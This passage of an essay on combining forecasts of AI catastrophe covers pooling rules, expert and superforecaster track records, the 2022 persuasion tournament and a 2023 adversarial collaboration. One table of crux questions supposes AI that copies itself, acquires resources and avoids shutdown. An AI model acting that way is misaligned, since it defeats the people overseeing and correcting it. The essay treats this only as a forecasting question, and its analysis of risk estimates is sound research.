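With equal weights, the two rules performed about equally well. As on Metaculus, fitting the weights helped more than changing the rule, but this time the linear pool gained far more.

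That reversal may have little to do with averaging, because the fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1. A linear pool with two weights of 0.4 turns a pair of 50% forecasts into 40%, so it can correct models that overestimate the chance of "yes". The fitted log-odds pool leaves those forecasts at 50% whatever its weights. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a similar bias in the newer models would favor the fitted linear pool. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models couldn't generally explain how weaker pairs beat the best model, so the bias is at most part of the explanation.

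Adding more models helped little. With fitted linear weights, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. At least one team of three did so in 12 groups, but teams of four or five did so in only 11. Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Igor Douven in which rules learned from past results beat the classical pools on forecasts from fifteen language models.

Results from Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters also suggest that forecasts need correction after pooling. On questions from the first half of 2025, a standard recalibration improved the Brier score by 0.016. It multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can correct a general bias toward "yes" as well as over- or underconfidence. In the autumn 2025 tournament, prize winners who capped their probabilities at a minimum and maximum tended to score higher than those who didn't.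 Capping, which is close to the opposite of extremizing, limits the penalty on the rare occasions when an AI system misreads a question and answers with near certainty.

The case for extremizing the forecasts of a group of language models is therefore weak. If their errors mostly match, the models have little separate evidence for extremizing to recover, and it will make their shared mistakes more confident.

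### What carries over to AI catastrophe

The questions in these tests were short-term. Baron and colleagues' questions stayed open for 56 days on average, and one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Aitchison and colleagues' questions resolved between May and July 2025. On short-term questions, forecasters often disagree because one has read something that another hasn't, and extremizing is designed for that situation. Forecasters who disagree about human extinction by 2100, however, have mostly read the same arguments and interpret them differently.

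The tests also contain little information about very low probabilities. Seaver's data stopped at 5%. Aitchison and colleagues raised anything lower to 5%, so the pooled forecasts they scored stopped there too. The two Metaculus analyses used a scale from 1% to 99%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar replaced forecasts of zero with 0.1%. The reference class's estimate of 0.4%, which makes the linear and logarithmic pools differ so much, would be unusual in any of these datasets.

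Scoring such forecasts is difficult even when the outcome is known, and after human extinction no one would be left to score them. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0072 for the linear pool of 8.5%, 0.0013 for the logarithmic pool of 3.6% and 0.00005 for the extremized 0.7%. The first two scores differ by about 0.006, which is similar to the gap between the two rules' average scores on Metaculus, but those averages came from hundreds of outcomes. It would take something like a hundred independent questions with the same estimates to tell the first two apart, and nobody has that many. With a hundred questions, about four of the events would happen if 3.6% is right and eight or nine if 8.5% is right.

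Without outcomes, nobody can fit an extremizing factor, check the prior or learn which sources deserve more weight. The largest gains came from fitted weights with language models and from recency weights on Metaculus, so the most successful methods in these tests are among the hardest to transfer to questions without outcomes. The tournaments also pooled many forecasts of the same kind, while the running example combines a base rate, a survey and a threat model. The logarithmic pool's good record therefore applies most directly to combining people's final judgments, such as the answers within the survey.

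Longer tests exist but are rare. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project on expert political judgment, which were asked in 1988 and 1997 and became fully resolvable only in 2022. They concern changes in national borders and in which countries are nuclear powers, so they combine long horizons with low base rates. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, because such changes are slow and have known causes, neither of which is true of an AI catastrophe.

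## How much weight experts, forecasters and trend lines have earned

Since nobody can fit weights to outcomes for human extinction, forecasters need other grounds for deciding how much each source should count.

### Grounds for a weight

Past accuracy is the most obvious reason to trust a forecaster. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year of IARPA's geopolitical tournament in the top 2%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years.

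That record doesn't show that superforecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compared the two, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Part of superforecasters' often-claimed 30% advantage over US intelligence analysts came from a better way of combining forecasts.

Knowledge of the subject is another reason, though specialists don't always forecast well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Experts may do better at forecasting AI because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, as the same paper points out.

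Recent estimates also deserve more weight than old ones, as the Metaculus results showed. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on October 31 of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A source's track record has to be relevant to the question. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections may have no special insight into whether AI systems will seek power.

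### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known procedure for turning past accuracy into weights. Analysts ask each expert roughly ten "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives low, middle and high values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

The analysts then give each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much by chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. The analysts use these weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real question.

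Suppose that on ten seed questions, one true answer falls below Anna's low value, four fall between her low and middle values, and five fall between her middle and high values. Her calibration score is 0.68. Ben's ranges are narrower, which gives him twice Anna's information score, but two true answers fall below his low values and two above his high ones, so his calibration score is 0.10. Multiplying each person's calibration score by their information score gives a ratio of 0.68 to 0.20, so Anna gets 77% of the weight and Ben 23%.

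In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights had the better combined score in 32 studies on the same seed questions used to set them, and in 26 when the analysts set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted pools were better calibrated on the held-out questions.

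This is fairly good evidence for performance weights when the seed questions resemble the real one. The closest available seed questions for AI extinction are short-term ones about AI and other global risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included dozens of them.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general existential risks. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and 30 years or more ahead.

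Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined teams that mixed the two, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The organizers knew that ordinary tournaments work poorly for this subject. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

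The tournament's experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The experts' median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI could therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher's estimate in 2022, which is a reason to give it less weight as a summary of expert opinion.

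### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
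| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts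 more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

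Individual participants did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, or roughly from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

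These results are a good reason to start from a trend line when forecasting a measured quantity, but a much weaker reason to trust one about catastrophes. As the institute notes, the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change would give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and would have a perfect score until extinction happened, however high the risk had been.

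The institute's researchers also found that the most accurate participants did not hold distinctive views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the researchers could have missed a weak link. A score based on only 38 questions also measures skill imprecisely, which would make any real link look weaker.

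Because there was no correlation, Cooke's method would help little here. Weighting participants by their scores on the 38 questions would probably change the group's extinction estimate very little. This may be partly because, as Karger and colleagues report, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If people expect much the same events over the next three years, those years' outcomes can't distinguish between them.

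### The expert panel's forecasts since 2025

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a new set of questions about AI almost every month. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations, and also includes about 60 superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 51% of the variation in the early forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing whom to trust can remove only about half of the uncertainty.

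AI progress has already outpaced some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers.

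The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey began, METR estimated that the longest software tasks any AI system could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was slightly below both medians but already within the panel's range of three to four hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

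If the length of tasks AI can complete grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, it would be doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would complete eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 for that milestone, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Either the panelists expected progress to slow, or many of them didn't check their two forecasts against each other.

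In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Six were still open. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

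The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what a simple base rate gives. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The base rate covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so the experts' short-term forecasts allowed for little speedup from AI.

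On November 20, 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof's 17 million lines of computer-checkable code were valid. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

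Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was for a proof around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Some users don't update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035.

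The panel's 10% should not be scored as its probability for this event, because its question has stricter conditions. It resolves on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and a majority of five specialists must agree that the solution likely needed AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay institute considers a problem solved only once at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

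AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay institute is keeping to its rules and won't award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The panel's question could therefore still resolve as "no" for 2027. If so, Mayland's 2% forecast would receive an excellent score even though the proof came a year before the deadline.

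Some forecasters gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, which was a sound reason. Others wrongly argued that AI would need an entirely new architecture, or that current systems couldn't do creative mathematics of this kind. A forecaster who cited the rule has earned more trust about AI than one who doubted that AI could do the work, even if both gave the same probability and so got the same score.

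The surprise also shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. P versus NP is another of the prize problems, and Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw prediction markets raise the probability of its resolution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low.

### How wording changes the answers

Before weighting a survey, a forecaster needs to know how respondents understood the questions. In a 2023 survey published in 2025, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when all human labor could be automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by the technology alone. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment. They also report that changing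 a question's framing can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Those differences are as large as the 13-year shift, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is more meaningful than a gap of the same size between two unrelated surveys, because the same team asked about the same milestone both times.

For extinction, wording mattered far more in the public survey that compared percentages with odds.

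The expert panel had a similar problem with a question about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid. One critic objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. For example, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. People who expected less had no separate option, and the labels may have made rapid change seem normal. One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes, and that other questions measured a wider range.

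Another criticism led the institute to correct its report. It had asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that the panel will split 30% slow, 40% moderate and 30% rapid should answer 30% for rapid, even though they see no chance that rapid will be the most popular choice. The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

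Anyone who pooled that 23% with real probabilities would have averaged two different quantities. Changing the weight on the 23% would not correct this error, and lowering it would only make the error harder to notice.

### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating risk

One could argue from these results that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are probably too low, because the superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. That conclusion depends on several separate claims.

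The claim that superforecasters underestimated AI progress is well supported, both by the four results in the tournament and by a conflict among their own forecasts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Putting the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs and spending into Cotra's model gives about 35%. They may have had good reasons to reject the model, but their low figure didn't follow from the trends they expected.

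Superforecasters may no longer underestimate progress relative to experts. In the 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, while the experts' was 2050, and they also expected eight-hour tasks sooner. The 2022 and 2026 surveys had different participants. Still, if slow timelines explain the low estimates of extinction risk in 2022, superforecasters should give higher ones now. Asking them the tournament's extinction question again would test this.

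The argument also assumes that their risk estimate was low because they expected slow progress, which is only partly true. According to their answers in the follow-up to the tournament, being certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate only about fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. Most of their disagreement with Carlsmith was about whether people could contain dangerous AI systems.

A defender of the argument could reply that fast progress makes AGI more dangerous because people have less time to prepare. The 1% covers every arrival date up to 2070, so a superforecaster could, without contradiction, give 1% overall and 5% for AGI that arrives before 2035. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a separate claim about safety work that benchmark scores don't test.

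The remaining assumption is that whoever was right about progress is more likely to be right about risk. Raiffa's rule for updating the weights in a linear pool shows how much this could matter. The product of the experts' probabilities for the four AI results is 65 times the product of the superforecasters', so if the groups started with equal weights, the experts would end up with 98.5% of the weight. But the four results were largely one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Counting them as a single result of average strength lowers the ratio to 2.8 and the experts' weight to 74%.

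| Weight on the experts | Linear pool of the tournament's medians (0.38% and 3%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 74% | 2.3% |
| 98.5% | 3.0% |

This calculation assumes that each group's forecasts of benchmarks and of extinction are right or wrong together. The near-zero correlations between accuracy and risk estimates are evidence against that assumption, but they aren't conclusive, because they are based on accuracy across all 38 questions. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more closely related to views about AI risk. If the assumption also covered expectations about technology in general, the climate results would return some weight to the superforecasters.

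The argument therefore justifies raising the superforecasters' estimate modestly, but not to 20%. It also gives no reason to think the experts' 3% is correct, since the experts underestimated AI progress too.

### Three sets of weights

The evidence is consistent with very different weights for the three invented estimates of 0.4%, 5% and 20%. The percentages in the table are illustrative, but someone could reasonably defend each set.

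| Main reason for the weights | Reference class | Survey | Threat model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source has a relevant record | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Past accuracy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Knowledge of AI and fit to the question | 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.5% | 9.4% |

Past accuracy favors simple algorithms, which matched or beat individual forecasters, and pooled judgments, which beat most individuals. Mechanistic threat models of extinction have no track record. Someone who cares more about how well a method fits the question can argue that no reference class contains superhuman AI and that only a threat model describes how it would kill everyone. A forecaster who finds neither argument convincing can weight the methods equally.

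With equal weights, the choice of pooling rule changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4. The choice of weights changes it by a factor of 3.2 under linear pooling and 5.6 under logarithmic pooling. A forecaster should therefore spend more time justifying the weights than choosing the rule.

The weights based on past accuracy apply a record from short-term questions to a different kind of event. Someone who thinks that record is only partly relevant can move partway back to equal weights. Going halfway gives the reference class 41.7%, the survey 36.7% and the threat model 21.7%. The linear pool is then 6.3% and the logarithmic pool 2.5%.

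The survey's weight matters least, because its 5% lies between the other two estimates. If a forecaster who started from equal weights halved the survey's weight relative to the others because it was several years old, the linear pool would rise from 8.5% to 9.2% and the logarithmic pool would fall from 3.6% to 3.4%. Most of the difference between the three sets of weights comes from how they divide the remaining weight between the reference class and the threat model, neither of which has a track record on events like human extinction.

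## Persistent disagreement and whether to report one number

Forecasters who can't agree on weights could try to resolve the underlying disagreement instead. If the people who trust a base rate and the people who trust a threat model disagree only because they have missed each other's arguments, enough discussion should bring their estimates together, and the weights would hardly matter. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament moved neither side much. The second test was more intensive and had fewer participants.

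### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. (The journal Risk Analysis published a later version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".)

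The organizers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organizers expected to give more than 10%. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view.

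The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
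| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the skeptics had little influence on the change. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

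Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's main arguments well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because the skeptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction gives a low risk, while multiplying those of the steps to survival gives a high one.

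More time might not have helped. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). But the organizers had picked people who strongly disagreed, and the skeptics had already taken part in one tournament without changing their minds. The study is therefore better evidence about committed forecasters than about undecided people.

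Disagreements like this also persist in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants and organizers also suggested about 250 "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The table shows five of the most informative. For each group, it gives the median probability of a "yes" by 2030 and the median risk of existential catastrophe if the answer is "yes".

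| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
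| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If safety researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would cut its estimate by three quarters, while the skeptics would not change theirs.

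The question about whether independent testers, such as METR, would find these abilities was expected to reduce disagreement between the groups the most. For a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to 30.3 points if testers found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues took the logarithmic pool of the pair's forecasts for a "yes", 15% and 31.5%, which gives a 22% chance. Weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, only about 5% smaller than the original. (They report 21.48, apparently because they measured disagreement on a different scale.)

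This result follows partly from arithmetic. People with consistent beliefs expect their future estimate to equal their present one on average. If two people agree on the chance that a question resolves "yes", and the more worried one would stay more worried either way, they should expect the gap between them to remain, however important the question is. To narrow the gap, they need a question whose answer they disagree about, while agreeing on what each answer would imply about the risk.

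Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would almost agree, because they would know whether the growth had happened. The real participants found no question whose answer would bring them that close by 2030, which suggests that they mostly disagree about what events would mean for the risk, or about events after 2030.

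One of the weaker questions, whether AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, has probably been settled since then. The skeptics gave it a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude helped find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which looks like a "yes", although that depends on the question's exact wording. According to their 2023 answers, a "yes" would leave both groups where they ended the study, with the skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%.

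### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when they considered a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a very large fall in human well-being, all caused by AI or its misuse.

| When the bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
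| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are medians of separate answers. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, giving this a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

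A large part of the dispute is therefore about timing, and a deadline of 2100 falls where the two groups differ most. The choice of pooling rule makes almost no difference for the thousand-year question, where 30% and 40% average 35% under the linear rule and 34.8% under the logarithmic one. It matters far more for existential catastrophe by 2100, where the groups' 0.12% and 20% average 10.1% under the linear rule and 1.7% under the logarithmic one.

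A longer deadline doesn't remove all of the disagreement. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. Some of the agreement in the table comes from including outcomes that most people would survive.

### What disagreement should do to an estimate

In theory, rational people shouldn't end up this far apart. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same priors must have identical estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the estimates, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

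The same paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it clearly fails here. The skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. People with such different priors can agree about the strength of every new piece of evidence and still remain just as far apart in log odds. For example, if one starts at 0.1% and the other at 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves them to 0.3% and 25%.

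Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they learn that someone equally well informed and equally capable has reached a different conclusion. Some hold that people should give the other person's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Beforehand, both would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Neither has since learned anything that favors their own answer. If one friend always favored their own answer, they could conclude after many disagreements that they were better at arithmetic, without ever checking who was right.

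Critics object that giving both answers equal weight ignores how each person reached theirs. If one friend calculated correctly and the other forgot to carry a digit, the bill supports the first friend's answer, and the first friend would become wrong by moving halfway toward the second. These critics conclude that someone who has reasoned well doesn't have to change their answer, because another person's mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports.

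The problem with this second view is that people who have reasoned badly usually feel as sure of themselves as people who have reasoned well. The two camps' final estimates in the collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160, so at least one camp was probably badly wrong, but members of both could have used this view to justify keeping their estimates.

Giving both estimates equal weight is also harder for AI risk than for a restaurant bill. The halfway point between 0.12% and 20% could be 10.1% or 1.7%, depending on the pooling rule. It is also unclear who counts as an equal, because each side could regard the other as worse at the kind of reasoning the question requires. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting.

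Joe Carlsmith treated other people's estimates as evidence of uncertain strength. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports moving somewhat, but not heavily, toward the superforecasters after they gave a 1% probability to the argument, which Carlsmith had put at 5%. Carlsmith hadn't found their written reviews very persuasive, considered their track record less proven on long-term questions, and had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried.

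But Carlsmith accepts that Bayesian reasoning required some change to the 5% estimate. If higher figures from the superforecasters would have raised it, lower ones must reduce it, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 5%. The reduction should be smaller the more strongly someone expected lower figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that higher figures would have raised the estimate to 8%. Someone who had expected lower figures with 80% confidence would have to move down to 4.25% on seeing them, since 0.8 × 4.25 + 0.2 × 8 = 5. Someone who had given them only a 50% chance would have to move down to 2%.

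Carlsmith's complaint about the written reviews is the weakest of these reasons because, as he acknowledges, good forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much each consideration matters, and that skill may not show in their written arguments.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary went much further than Carlsmith. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. The commenter also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right.

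But the skeptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either, and several members of that group also had strong forecasting records. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk. The fact that the skeptics weren't persuaded is therefore some evidence against the concerned group's arguments, but much weaker evidence than the commenter suggests.

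Forecasters who disagree can report two estimates instead of choosing between keeping their own view and moving toward other people's. The first is an independent impression, formed without adjusting for others' views, which can be pooled with other forecasts. The second is an all-things-considered estimate, which includes that adjustment and which they can use for their own decisions.

### What a group's median hides

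Forecasters within a group can disagree more than the groups do, and the group's median hides this. The 11 skeptics' first forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, but the middle half still ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

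The logarithmic pool is sensitive to tiny estimates, which matters a great deal with spreads like these. If ten people give 0.1% and an eleventh gives 0.0000001%, that one answer lowers the pooled probability by more than two thirds, and a reader who saw only the result couldn't tell that this had happened.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that essay, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers at all. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A probability can be part of that justification only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

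Narayanan and Kapoor reject using past frequencies to estimate AI risk because they see no suitable reference class. They also see no theory that could be used instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government responses to it. That leaves personal judgment, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

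Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be good enough, because no one can tell from scores that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score.

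These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the log score. If every question were about an event that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough. That is still far more than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, and skill with other rare events might not carry over to AI. But researchers could, in principle, detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

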